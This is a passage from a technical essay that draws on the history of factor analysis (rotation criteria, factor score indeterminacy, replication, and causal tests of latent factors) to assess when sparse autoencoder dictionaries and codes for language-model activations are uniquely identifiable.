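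An older criterion, quartimax, maximizes the sum of the fourth powers of all the loadings. Kaiser showed that this simplifies each test's row of L and often keeps a general factor. Quartimax and varimax agree on the four tests. But if the second loading is 0.2 instead of 0.4, quartimax keeps the general ability, while varimax still splits it into a verbal and a spatial ability. Both solutions fit the correlations perfectly, so whether the analyst finds a general ability depends on the choice of criterion.

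This seems to be purely a convention, and Kaiser's own words support that view. A commentary in Psychometrika quotes him calling Thurstone's rules "ambiguous, arbitrary, and mathematically unmanageable". Kaiser also noticed that tests with large loadings dominate the criterion, so he rescaled all tests to count equally, but he conceded that there was "no rational basis for choosing among different weighting schemes". Scaling the columns also changes the result. Dividing each column of the four-test loadings by its length makes every entry 0.5 or −0.5, and varimax then separates the verbal and spatial tests with exact zeros. Harris and Kaiser's 1964 "orthoblique" method uses this idea, which leads to the two correlated abilities in the table.

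Kaiser argued that the ultimate standard for a rotation is factorial invariance, meaning that the same factors should reappear when the analyst changes the set of tests. This is similar to asking whether a latent reappears in another dictionary. He proved that varimax has this property when there are two factors and each test belongs to one of two pure clusters. The Psychometrika commentary criticizes this result because it fails with more than two clusters and because, in the case Kaiser proved, minimizing the varimax criterion instead of maximizing it would give the same invariance. A method can therefore return the same axes every time even if they are the wrong ones.

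### When the data do pick out the axes

Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956 that if the factors follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, every rotation fits the whole distribution of the data equally well, not just the correlations. Statistics textbooks long treated this result as settling whether the data can favor one rotation, but they still recommend rotation because it makes factors easier to interpret. Rohe and Zeng argue that the usual reading of the result is mistaken because the result depends on the factors being Gaussian.

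James Clerk Maxwell showed in 1860 that if several variables are independent and their joint distribution looks the same after every rotation, the variables must be Gaussian. The joint distribution of independent non-Gaussian variables therefore changes under some rotations, and its shape can reveal where the axes belong. Correlations do not capture this shape because they use only products of two variables at a time.

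Suppose two independent factors are each zero 90% of the time and otherwise equal to +3.16 or −3.16 with equal probability, so that each has variance 1. The average fourth power of each factor is 10. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the mixtures $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_1-f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which still have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, but their average fourth power is only 6.5. The varimax criterion is higher when fourth powers are larger, so maximizing it on the factor scores recovers the original factors. For Gaussian factors, the average fourth power is 3 at every angle, so the criterion can't distinguish one rotation from another.

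The kurtosis of a centred variable is its average fourth power divided by its squared variance. Rohe and Zeng require it to be above 3, the Gaussian value. Being non-Gaussian is not enough. For example, two factors spread evenly over an interval each have a kurtosis of 1.8, and mixing them equally raises it to 2.4, so varimax would choose the mixtures. Sparsity can guarantee a high enough kurtosis. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3 if its fourth moment is finite. On their account, Thurstone's search for zeros and streaks was an informal check that the axes could be recovered.

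Their main theorem states that principal components analysis followed by varimax recovers the factors, up to order and sign, under these conditions:

- The observations are independent draws from one distribution.
- Within each observation the factors are fully independent of one another, which is stronger than being uncorrelated.
- Every factor has a kurtosis above 3, and its tails are not too heavy.
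- The numbers of observations and of measured variables grow together, while the number of factors stays fixed.

Rohe and Zeng stress that independence is sufficient but not necessary, and they report that the method works well with correlated factors in practice. The kurtosis condition matters more, because when the factors are nearly Gaussian, the axes are identifiable in theory but very hard to find. Pensky (2023), in *Seconder of the vote of thanks to Rohe & Zeng*, simulated two factors without noise. With a kurtosis of 9, the typical error in the recovered factors fell from 0.17 to 0.08 as the sample grew from 100 to 500. With a kurtosis of 3.25, it fell only from 0.34 to 0.30.

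The theorem does not settle the dispute over g. It can apply either to people's factor scores or to the loadings of the tests. If abilities are normally distributed in the population, the theorem can identify the factors only through the loadings, which depend on which tests psychologists chose to write. The loadings will show streaks if each test calls on one skill, but may not if the tests mix skills.

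Even when analysts know which loadings are zero, the correlations do not always determine the others up to sign. In *Matching-Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis*, Sturma counted the possible patterns of zeros for up to seven measured variables and three factors, keeping only those with enough well-placed zeros to rule out rotation. The correlations determine the loadings up to sign in 174 of these 562 patterns. In the others, they leave open how much of each variable's variance is shared.

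Even when the axes are clear, analysts still have to choose the number of factors. Rohe and Zeng applied their method to citations among 22,688 academic journals. With ten factors, they got broad fields such as medicine and economics, and the main statistics journals loaded on both a computing factor and an economics factor. With fifty, a "Probability and Statistics" factor appeared, and with a hundred it split in two, which looks much like feature splitting in SAEs. They found all three versions meaningful and concluded that no single number of factors is correct.

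### What transfers to sparse autoencoders

An SAE's sparsity penalty, which slightly favoured dictionary A over B, does during training roughly what varimax does after a factor model is fitted. The factor literature gives a reason beyond tidiness to prefer the sparse description, because it can be the true one if the model's activations really are sums of independent, rarely active quantities. Many plausible concepts are rare enough for this to apply; for example, an on-off variable as rare as Arabic script in Bricken and colleagues' training data has a kurtosis of about 770.

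The assumption in that argument needs evidence from outside the SAE. Training forces latents to be sparse, so their sparsity is not evidence that the underlying quantities were sparse. Similarly, varimax returns a set of axes even for a perfectly round cloud of points. Thurstone wrote that a plot of such a cloud "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn", and he would not interpret factors before looking at the plots. Independence is also doubtful, because concepts in text tend to occur together.

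Identifiability can also vary within one model. Suppose an activation contains one sparse quantity and two Gaussian ones, all independent. Rotating the two Gaussian quantities into each other leaves the data unchanged, but the axis of the sparse quantity is fixed. Removing the sparse quantity would therefore be a well-defined edit, unlike removing "the first Gaussian one".

The theorem does not cover SAEs. Pensky lists sparse dictionary learning among the method's applications, but varimax finds k perpendicular axes in a k-dimensional space, and an SAE usually has far more directions than dimensions. Uniqueness in that setting requires separate theorems. The size of the dictionary is another obstacle. Han (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, examines what happens when the number of factors grows with the data or the kurtosis falls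 toward the Gaussian value, and leaves the exact conditions for success open.

SAEs also differ from the factor model in their encoder. In the factor model, an analyst who rotates the loadings can always rotate the scores to compensate, so every rotation fits equally well. An SAE usually can't compensate this way, because a ReLU encoder never returns a negative number. To rebuild the vector (1, 3), for example, dictionary B would need a value of −1.41 on its second direction. The differences between two SAEs trained on the same activations must therefore come from something other than free rotation. The data could determine some latents in a dictionary closely and others hardly at all.

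## Why factor scores are not unique and how analysts tested whether a factor was real

Even if the analysts of the four mental tests agree on the axes and know every loading exactly, they can't work out how much general ability a particular person has. Each person supplies four scores, but in the model these depend on six unknowns, which are the two factors and one part specific to each test. In general, with p tests and k factors, there are p measurements and p + k unknowns, so different sets of factor scores can all satisfy the model. Statisticians call this factor score indeterminacy. It matters for edits because ablating a latent depends on its value on a given input as well as its direction.

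### Two versions of the same factor

Suppose someone scores 1 on all four tests, which is one standard deviation above average on each. The best linear prediction of this person's general ability is 1.21, with a typical error of 0.39. The same scores could easily come from a true value of 1.6 with −0.12 for the part peculiar to each test (0.7 × 1.6 − 0.12 = 1), or from a true value of 0.8 with 0.44 for that part.

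In a 1928 review of Spearman's book *The Abilities of Man*, the mathematician Edwin Wilson pointed out that one could construct several different variables that would all serve as g. He and Spearman disputed the point for more than a decade. As Peeters recounts, H. T. H. Piaggio showed in the 1930s that g splits into a part that the test scores determine and a part that they do not, and that varying the second part produces different versions of g. In 1955, Louis Guttman extended the analysis to several correlated factors and quantified how far apart two versions can be.

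Guttman's number follows from Piaggio's split. Write a factor with variance 1 as

$$f = \hat f + u$$

where $\hat f$ is the best linear prediction of the factor from the tests and u is the remainder, which is uncorrelated with every test. Let R be the correlation between f and $\hat f$. Then $\hat f$ has variance R² and u has variance 1 − R². Now reverse the sign of the remainder:

$$f' = \hat f - u$$

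This new variable also has variance 1, and it has the same correlation with every test as f does. Adjusting the test-specific parts to compensate gives a complete solution that fits exactly as well. The two versions share $\hat f$ and have opposite remainders, so their correlation is

$$R^2 - (1 - R^2) = 2R^2 - 1$$

No two versions can correlate less than this, since their remainders are exact opposites. With R = 0.9, which most psychologists would consider a good result, two equally valid versions of a factor can have a correlation as low as 0.62. When R² is 0.5, they can be uncorrelated, and below that they can be negatively correlated.

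The remainder needn't have anything to do with the people taking the tests. In the construction Peeters describes, u can come from a random number generator, as long as it has the right variance and no relation to the test scores. Adding this random noise to each person's predicted score therefore produces a variable that meets every requirement the model places on general ability.

In the four-test example, R² is 0.85 for general ability and 0.65 for the contrast between verbal and spatial skill, so the lowest possible correlations are 0.70 and 0.29. Rotating to the two uncorrelated abilities makes R² about 0.75 for both and the lowest correlation about 0.50. The choice of axes shifts the indeterminacy from one factor to another without removing it. Peter Schönemann showed in 1971 that for p tests and k uncorrelated factors, the average of these minimum correlations, counting the test-specific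 parts along with the factors, is (p − k)/(p + k) whatever the loadings are. With four tests and two factors, the average is one third. Schönemann and Ming-Mei Wang published further results in 1972, and their work revived a subject that had received little attention for more than a decade.

### One uncertain quantity or many candidates

David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that indeterminacy was less of a puzzle than psychologists thought, because they had treated a person's factor score as an unknown constant when the model treats it as a random quantity. Given the test scores, the model gives a probability distribution for the factor score, called the posterior distribution. For the person above, if the factors follow a bell curve, general ability has a posterior mean of 1.21 and a standard deviation of 0.39. On this view, those two numbers contain all the information the tests provide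 about that person's general ability, and indeterminacy is the spread of the posterior distribution.

Michael Maraun took the other side in 1996, in the lead article of a special issue of *Multivariate Behavioral Research*. He argued that many different variables satisfy the model and that nothing in the model makes one of them *the* factor, so the analyst is not dealing with a single quantity whose value is uncertain. Commentaries on his article were sharply divided.

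Peeters agrees with Bartholomew that analysts should report the uncertainty but denies that this solves the problem. The posterior mean is the most plausible score, but it lacks some of the properties that the model assigns to a factor. In the four-test example, predicted general ability has a variance of 0.85, while the model requires 1. Peeters adds that analysts name a factor by its loadings, which are the same for every version of the factor. Two versions of the verbal–spatial contrast would therefore get the same name even if they correlated at only 0.29.

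The two sides seem to be answering different questions. If the quantity can be determined outside the model, as the length of a box can be measured with a ruler, then it has one true value and Bartholomew's description is right. If the factor is just whatever satisfies the equations, nothing makes one version correct, and computing a posterior distribution doesn't change that. The dispute therefore has to be settled separately for each factor, based on whether the analyst has evidence from outside the factor analysis that the factor corresponds to something real.

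### Why more measurements help

Piaggio had already noticed that the indeterminate part of g shrinks as tests are added to the battery. Peeters proves more generally that as the number of measured variables goes to infinity, R goes to 1 for every factor and all versions of a factor converge. The table shows the lowest possible correlation between two versions as the four-test battery grows with the same pattern of loadings.

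| Number of tests | General ability | Verbal–spatial contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 400 | 0.996 | 0.989 |

Testing more people does not have this effect, because the calculation already assumes perfectly known loadings. Each person has to supply more measurements.

The proof requires that the number of factors stay fixed as variables are added, that every factor affect a fixed share of the variables, and that its effects not fade toward zero. If the extra tests in the table depended on general ability alone, the figure for the contrast would stay at 0.29 however many were added. Peeters also warns that methods that force many loadings to zero reduce determinacy, because they leave fewer variables from which to estimate each factor. Rotating a fitted solution toward simple structure does not reduce determinacy.

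The theorem requires far fewer factors than measurements. A language model's activation vector has thousands of entries, but the usual sparse autoencoder has even more latents, so the theorem, like the varimax theorem, does not cover it.

Peeters connects factor indeterminacy to a newer problem in variational autoencoders, which are networks that learn a probability distribution over hidden variables. In "posterior collapse", the distribution for a hidden variable stops depending on the input. This is the case R = 0, where the measurements carry no information about the factor. Peeters argues that this is a general feature of such models rather than a fault of particular training methods, and that stacking layers makes it worse because each higher layer has fewer variables below it to determine it.

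### Factor analysis on data with known causes

Analysts can test whether factors correspond to anything real by analysing data whose causes are known. *Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis* (Armstrong, 1967) describes a fictional operations researcher, Tom Swift, who has to classify 63 metal boxes and knows nothing about geometry or metals. Swift's staff record eleven properties of each box. Five of them (length, width, thickness, density and cost per pound) determine the other six, including volume, weight and surface area.

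Swift extracts principal components, which are weighted sums of the measurements chosen to capture as much variance as possible, and rotates them. Three components account for 90.7% of the variance. This does not impress Armstrong, because a simple set of formulas would have explained the data perfectly. Swift names the components compactness, intensity and shortness, though he has trouble with the first. None of them is one of the five causes. When he adds nine more properties, such as hardness and melting point, he gets five components with names like "impressiveness" and "transference".

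Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, replied that Armstrong had shown only what happens when the analyst makes bad choices. Swift used principal components instead of a factor model, used a crude rule to keep three of them, and required them to be uncorrelated. But the boxes' dimensions were correlated, because Armstrong had generated them so that length was at least as great as width, and width at least as great as thickness. Several measurements were also products of the dimensions, while factor analysis assumes that measurements are sums of the factors' contributions.

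Armstrong's data were no longer available, so Preacher and MacCallum used a correlation matrix that the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker had built by similar rules. They first repeated Swift's analysis and got nearly the same three components. Then they fitted a factor model with correlated factors, choosing the number of factors by comparison with random data. They found four, which they could easily identify as thickness, width, length, and a combination of density and cost per pound.

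The reply succeeds on the three dimensions but is less convincing on the fourth factor, which still merges density and cost, two properties that Armstrong counted as separate causes. Preacher and MacCallum accept the merger because cost had only one measurement of its own and was correlated with density in the data. That is reasonable for a summary of these boxes, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted to make a box cheaper without making it lighter, and the analysis doesn't show that cost and density can vary separately.

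Armstrong's example of this danger is surface area and volume, which correlate at 0.969 across the boxes. A very thin box can have the same surface area as a cube but much less volume, so Swift would be wrong to drop one measure because of the correlation, as he might. The correlation holds only for boxes like those in the sample, and an intervention can easily produce a box unlike them. The same worry applies to a latent that merges two concepts.

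Preacher and MacCallum also say that score indeterminacy rarely matters for interpreting factors, because analysts don't need to compute anyone's scores. Peeters calls this view a common misunderstanding, because the loadings don't determine what the factor means. Even if Preacher and MacCallum are right about interpretation, their argument doesn't apply to ablating a latent, which requires the scores.

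### Findings from random numbers

People can find plausible meanings for factors even when the data are random. In *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis*, Armstrong and Soelberg (1968) labelled random numbers as ratings of supervisors by 50 employees on 20 traits, then ran a factor analysis. Nine factors captured 71% of the variance, and Armstrong and Soelberg found each one easy to name. For instance, they interpreted a factor that grouped "warm", "active", "enthusiastic" and "ambitious" as social leadership. They could even recall published studies that supported the results.

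Armstrong and Soelberg then looked at 46 papers from six journals to see how many included checks that would have caught such a mistake. Thirty reported no measure of reliability, and 21 of those reported no measure of validity either. They proposed three safeguards: splitting the sample and factoring each half separately, writing down the expected factors in advance, or running the same analysis on random data of the same size for comparison. The third is an early version of the comparisons with random models that researchers now make for sparse autoencoders.

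Writing down the expected factors is a safeguard only if the analysis can contradict them. J. P. Guilford had a theory that divided intelligence into 120 abilities, and much of his evidence came from rotating factors toward the loadings the theory predicted. In 1973 John Horn and J. R. Knapp did the same with randomly generated hypotheses and also found strong support. An analyst who is free to rotate can bring a solution close to almost any target, so a good fit after such a rotation is weak evidence for the theory. A researcher who searches a dictionary of a million latents for one that fits "deception" has a similar freedom, although the method is different.

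### Replication and the congruence coefficient

To say that a factor has appeared again in a second sample, one needs a measure of similarity. The usual one is Tucker's congruence coefficient. For two columns of loadings a and b on the same tests, it is

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \,\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Congruence is the cosine of the angle between the two columns of loadings, just as decoder cosine is for two latents. Unlike a correlation, it does not subtract each column's average first. This matters for mental tests because their loadings on a general factor are mostly positive, and even two long columns of unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 have a congruence of about 0.75.

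*A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* reports that analysts have proposed cut-offs from 0.80 to 0.95 for the congruence coefficient, mostly as rules of thumb. To find a better basis for a cut-off, Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge asked practitioners of factor analysis in 2006 to judge how similar pairs of factors were. They concluded that values from 0.85 to 0.94 correspond to fair similarity, and that two factors can be treated as equal above 0.95. These figures are a better guide than rules of thumb, but they reflect when experts would interpret two factors in the same way, and the study involved no interventions on the factors.

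In the four-test example, general ability and the uncorrelated version of verbal ability have a congruence of 0.87, which counts as fair similarity. Removing one is still far from equivalent to removing the other, with a relative squared error of 0.66. Their loadings are similar, but the factors correlate at only 0.71, so the two removals subtract different amounts from the same person. The two versions of verbal ability have a congruence of 0.96, and their relative squared error was an acceptable 0.14.

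A statistically significant congruence coefficient doesn't show that two factors are the same. Korth and Tucker (1975), in *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data*, simulated how large the coefficient becomes when one matches factor patterns that are similar only by chance. This is a sensible baseline but a low standard. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient* notes that values below 0.80 are often significant even for factors known to differ.

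J. E. Everett suggested in 1983 using replication to choose the number of factors. The analyst splits the sample, factors each half, and uses both sets of results to compute predicted scores for the same people. The analyst keeps a solution only if each factor's two sets of scores correlate at about 0.9 or more. Comparing scores is closer to what an edit requires than comparing loadings, because it would catch the case above. But it doesn't remove Guttman's indeterminacy, because the predicted scores $\hat f$ can agree perfectly between halves even when R is low.

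Replication also doesn't reveal an error that the method makes every time. For example, Swift's three components reappeared in Preacher and MacCallum's data, but they aren't the properties Armstrong used to build the boxes.

### Does the factor do the causing?

A factor that fits well and replicates may still have no effect on other variables. Psychologists often find that one factor accounts for the answers to a questionnaire, average the answers, and then study the average as a cause of health or income. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, point out that a good fit is no evidence for treating the average as a cause. The correlations among the answers would be the same if each answer, or whatever lies behind it, had its own effect on health or income.

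They call a factor structural if everything else in the world relates to the questionnaire items only through it. This has a testable consequence, even though nobody can observe the factor. Let each item be $x_i = l_i f + e_i$ and let Z be any other variable, such as a treatment or a later outcome. If the factor is structural, then

$$\frac{E(x_i \mid Z = z) - E(x_i \mid Z = z^*)}{l_i}$$

is the same for every item i. Suppose a treatment raises the factor by half a unit. An item with loading 0.8 should then rise by 0.4 and an item with loading 0.4 by 0.2. If the treatment moves one item and leaves the other where it was, it can't be working through the factor alone.

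The condition holds whether Z is a cause of the factor, an effect of it, or neither, as when poverty influences both. The test therefore needs no adjustment for confounding.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, five statements that people rate from 1 to 7. A single factor fits the scale well, and the paper that introduced it has more than 34,000 citations. In an earlier study of 12,998 people in the American Health and Retirement Study, those who scored in the top third were 0.74 times as likely to die within four years as those in the bottom third. Individually, four of the statements gave similar ratios, between 0.72 and 0.85. The fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", had a ratio of 0.98, or practically no association.

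The formal test shows that this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. With death as Z, the test statistic was 57.25, whereas it would average about 4 if the factor were structural (P = 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹). This version of the test uses estimated loadings, which could be wrong if the items share errors. A second version doesn't use loadings but needs a Z with at least three values, so the analysts combined death with earlier physical activity to make four groups. The statistic was then 141.73, compared with an expected 8 for a structural factor.

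They conclude that no single quantity of life satisfaction both underlies the five answers and accounts for all their links to mortality. The scale may still be useful for describing how people regard their lives, but the result doesn't identify the right causal structure. Dropping the fifth statement might fix the scale for mortality but not for other outcomes. Passing the test wouldn't prove that a factor is structural, though passing with many different treatments and outcomes would be good evidence. In *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, VanderWeele (2024) adds causal relations between factors as another difficulty and cites work on how data from a single time can leave even the number of factors undetermined.

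### Practical rules for any latent variable

This record supports some working rules for anyone who wants to act on a quantity that they inferred from data, whether it is a factor or a latent in a sparse autoencoder:

1. Run the whole procedure on random data as well, including the naming. A name that comes easily is weak evidence if random data also produce nameable results.
2. State what the variable should do before looking for it, and count the candidates in the search. If the method can adjust the solution toward the hypothesis, give it some false hypotheses too.
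3. When comparing two versions of a variable, compare their values on the same inputs as well as their loadings or directions. Report the actual figures, because a verdict of "similar" depends on a cut-off that someone chose for another purpose.
4. Test the variable on cases where things that usually go together come apart, like the thin box. An intervention is likely to create such cases.
5. Use evidence that played no part in the fitting. If several measurements are supposed to reflect one underlying quantity, a change that acts through that quantity should shift all of them, each in proportion to its loading.

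## Checking whether theory guarantees a unique dictionary and unique codes

The varimax theorem doesn't cover dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, but other uniqueness theorems do. Most come from research on sparse coding in signal processing and neuroscience. Some cover only the decoder directions, but a guarantee for ablation must also cover the codes.

### How sparsity can determine the directions

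Let D be the matrix whose columns are the m decoder directions, so that a code z reconstructs the vector Dz (ignoring the bias). Suppose each activation is a multiple of a single column of D. The activations then lie on m lines through the origin. Any other dictionary of m directions that reconstructs them with one active latent each must have its directions along the same m lines, even if m is far larger than the number of dimensions. It can differ from D only in the order and lengths of its directions.

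If each activation combines two dictionary directions, it lies on the plane they span. The plane through d₁ and d₂ meets the plane through d₁ and d₃ along the line of d₁, so the planes together determine the directions. Rotating the dictionary made no difference with Gaussian factors, but here it would move the dictionary's planes away from the data.

Codes may not be unique if there are too few dimensions. In three dimensions, any two different planes through the origin meet in a line, so the plane of d₁ and d₂ meets the plane of d₃ and d₄. A nonzero vector on that line has two codes, each with two active latents. In four dimensions, two such planes normally meet only at the origin.

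The spark condition makes this precise. A dictionary satisfies it at sparsity k if, for any two codes z and z′ with at most k active latents each,

$$Dz = Dz' \;\Rightarrow\; z = z'$$

This condition is equivalent to every set of 2k or fewer directions being linearly independent, because z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. The earlier toy dictionary, with three directions in two dimensions, satisfies the condition at k = 1 but not at k = 2, which is why (3, 4) could be written exactly as two different sums of directions.

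*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every matrix with at least 2k rows satisfies the spark condition, however many columns it has. An SAE with 40 active latents needs only 80 rows, and its dictionary has 768 if the activations are 768-dimensional. But "almost every" refers to matrices with randomly drawn entries, and training does not draw dictionary directions at random. Checking whether a particular dictionary satisfies the condition is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for large dictionaries.

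### The uniqueness theorem and its data requirement

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that enough varied data determines the dictionary when the spark condition holds. Suppose D satisfies the condition at sparsity k and generates the data from a suitable set of k-sparse codes. Any other dictionary of m directions that rebuilds the data exactly, with at most k active latents per vector, must be D with its directions reordered and rescaled, and with the codes reordered and rescaled to match. The proof uses a counting argument. Each combination of k directions in D supplies so many samples that at least k of them must also share a combination in the other dictionary. The two combinations therefore span the same k-dimensional space, and comparing where these spaces intersect recovers the individual directions.

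Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the theorem to TopK SAEs under three conditions:

1. Every code has at most k active latents, which TopK guarantees.
2. The reconstruction error is close to zero on sufficiently varied data.
3. The encoder passes a round trip: if one decodes any k-sparse code and encodes the result, the same code comes back.

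The round trip implies the spark condition, because if two different codes decoded to the same vector, the encoder would have to return both codes for that vector.

In an artificial test with 16 known directions in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time, a TopK SAE recovered the directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. Song and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the variety condition for real activations, because it concerns the hidden process that produced the data. They therefore treat agreement between SAEs trained on real activations as evidence of approximate consistency, not as a formal guarantee.

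The theorem also requires an enormous amount of data. Even its less demanding version, with randomly drawn codes, needs k + 1 samples from every combination of k directions. A dictionary of 4,096 latents with 40 active has about 3 × 10⁹⁶ combinations, while Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs of that size on 512 million activations. These counts are sufficient, but the true requirement may be far lower. On artificial data built from 4,096 random directions, the best design that Nelson and colleagues tried gave almost the same dictionary in every run after about 80 million samples, with an average decoder cosine of 0.999. Garfinkle and Hillar also prove that as few as m combinations can be enough, provided that all the combinations containing a given direction have only that direction in common.

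### Two accurate codes from one dictionary

To state the definition of identifiability that Nelson and colleagues use, take two SAEs trained independently on the same distribution, with encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′. The SAE is nearly identifiable if, for almost every activation x,

$$\lVert f(x) - \Pi f'(x)\rVert \le \epsilon_z \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert D - D'\Pi^{\top}\rVert \le \epsilon_D$$

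where Π is a single matrix that reorders latents and may flip their signs. This doesn't require a true dictionary to compare with, so researchers can test it on real models. It has little content until someone says how small the margins must be, since two unrelated dictionaries also satisfy it with large enough margins.

To show that agreement on D is not enough, Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary with four directions in one plane. For example, take (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894), and let x = (4, 5). With two active latents, there are four ways to rebuild x exactly using only positive values:

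| Active latents | Values | Ablating latent 1 removes | Ablating latent 4 removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 and 5 | (4, 0) | nothing |
| 1 and 4 | 1.5 and 5.59 | (1.5, 0) | (2.5, 5) |
| 2 and 3 | 3 and 4.47 | nothing | nothing |
| 3 and 4 | 2.24 and 4.47 | nothing | (2, 4) |

The earlier example compared a sum of two directions with a single direction, so the sparser option was an obvious choice. Here all four codes are equally sparse and have no error, so a TopK SAE's loss is the same for each. An L1 penalty would be lowest for the code that uses latents 3 and 4, whose values have the smallest total.

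The proof doesn't show that trained SAEs behave this way, because it puts every dictionary direction in the same k-dimensional space. Such a dictionary is far more crowded than any useful one and fails the spark condition. The paper's measurements are better evidence about real SAEs. For TopK SAEs trained from different seeds on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but only about 40% of the latents active on a token in either SAE were active in both.

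### The restricted isometry property

The spark condition rules out exact ties, but two different codes can still give almost the same vector. The restricted isometry property measures how close a dictionary comes to this. It holds at level δ if

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse code z. For two directions of length 1, the smallest possible δ is the absolute value of their cosine. For the four directions in the table, δ can't be below 1, because some nonzero codes decode to zero.

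Suppose the property holds for codes with up to 2k active latents, and two k-sparse codes z and z′ each rebuild x to within ε. Then D(z − z′) has length at most 2ε, so

$$\lVert z - z'\rVert \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}$$

With a small error and a δ well below 1, the codes must nearly agree.

Checking this for every set of 80 latents out of 4,096 is impossible in practice. Nelson and colleagues check only sets formed by combining the active latents of two inputs from the data. They prove that two SAEs have nearly the same directions and codes if this approximate version and some further assumptions hold. For instance, each latent must be the only one shared by some pair of observed combinations of active latents, and the values within a combination must vary enough. While formalizing the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, they found that their original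 assumption about variation was too weak and replaced it.

Their measurements suggest that latents in trained dictionaries overlap somewhat more than random directions do. Among the 80 latents most relevant to a token, a TopK latent's squared cosines with the other 79 add up to 0.18 on average, whereas random directions in 768 dimensions would give about 0.10. However, the theorem depends on the worst set of latents, and a few sets can overlap much more than this average indicates.

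### Which conditions trained SAEs meet

The SAEs most clearly fail the theorem's condition on reconstruction error. For activations of length 1, Nelson and colleagues' formula allows an error of at most 1/(24√k), even if the latents are perfectly perpendicular and the codes are as varied as possible. With k = 40, that is 0.7% of the activation's length. Their TopK SAE on Pythia has a mean squared error of 0.166, which corresponds to about 41% of the length, and their most accurate design has an error of about 38%. The theorem therefore covers none of the SAEs they trained on real activations. With errors this large, even the simpler bound above, which assumes a shared dictionary, would allow two codes to differ by about 0.8, nearly the length of the activation.

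SAEs that allow only positive values also tend to learn pairs of nearly opposite directions, as Nelson and colleagues report from earlier work. If d and −d are both in the dictionary, they are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails even at k = 1 and the theorems no longer apply as written. This is partly an artefact of the theory, which allows negative values. In these SAEs, a positive amount of d can't be confused with a positive amount of −d. When Nelson and colleagues let latents take negative values, which removes the need for such pairs, the overlap in active latents on Pythia rose from 40% to 63%.

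Concepts that always occur together cause a different problem. If two directions are always active together and their amounts vary independently, the data can determine the plane they span but not the directions themselves. The same problem arises when one concept implies the other. The word "short" always starts with S, so no text can show the specific concept without the general one. Barez and colleagues describe how a latent for "short" absorbs part of the direction for "starts with S", and the general latent then fails to activate on that word. Concepts in language often form such hierarchies, so many latents probably don't meet the condition that each concept sometimes occurs without the other.

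When an SAE has more latents than dimensions, a standard encoder can pass the round trip only approximately, however long it trains, because it uses a single matrix multiplication. For k of at least 2, recovering every k-sparse code exactly would require each encoder row to give 1 on its own decoder direction and 0 on all the others. The product of the encoder and decoder matrices would then be the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m, but the product's rank can't exceed the number of dimensions.

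In one test by Nelson and colleagues on artificial data, matched directions had an average cosine of 0.94, but one-pass encoders agreed on only 49% of active latents. Using a slower search algorithm with the same dictionaries raised agreement to 91%. On Pythia, however, replacing the one-pass encoder with one that refines its code over five steps improved reconstruction but reduced the overlap from 53% to 38%. A better encoder is evidently not enough for real activations, and Nelson and colleagues suspect that training does not find the best solution.

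The theorems also assume that the analyst knows the true sparsity, k, and the true dictionary size. The analyst can't choose k by reconstruction error, which keeps falling as k grows. Song and colleagues find that agreement between runs falls when k is too large or too small. Surplus latents also reduce agreement. With 160 latents for 80 true directions, their SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.95 but agreed with each other at only 0.77, because several latents could stand for the same direction. Garfinkle and Hillar's guarantee shrinks quickly as surplus latents are added. If there are 4,096 true directions and each occurs in 40 combinations, only 196 of them are guaranteed to appear in an SAE with 100 extra latents.

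Real activations might not come from a sparse dictionary. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) allows for this by studying what any optimal dictionary must look like, whatever produced the data. Barez and colleagues think strongly overlapping directions are probably unavoidable in language models, and advise researchers to present latents as one valid approximate decomposition. This advice is sensible, but the theorems' conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so failing them doesn't prove that any particular latent is unstable.

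### Concepts that fill a plane or a curve

So far each concept has had a single direction, but a concept's values can also form a curve or surface in activation space, called a manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study such concepts in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* In Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, the days of the week form a loop, and temperatures, years and colours also form smooth shapes. Gradually moving an activation from one value's average position to another's, such as from Wednesday's to Thursday's, changes the model's output smoothly, so the shape has some effect on behaviour.

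Suppose a model stores the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, with 15 degrees per hour. Four latents pointing at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active. Rotating all four latents by the same angle, whatever it is, gives another set that can do this. If all times are equally common, neither reconstruction error nor sparsity can be used to choose between these sets.

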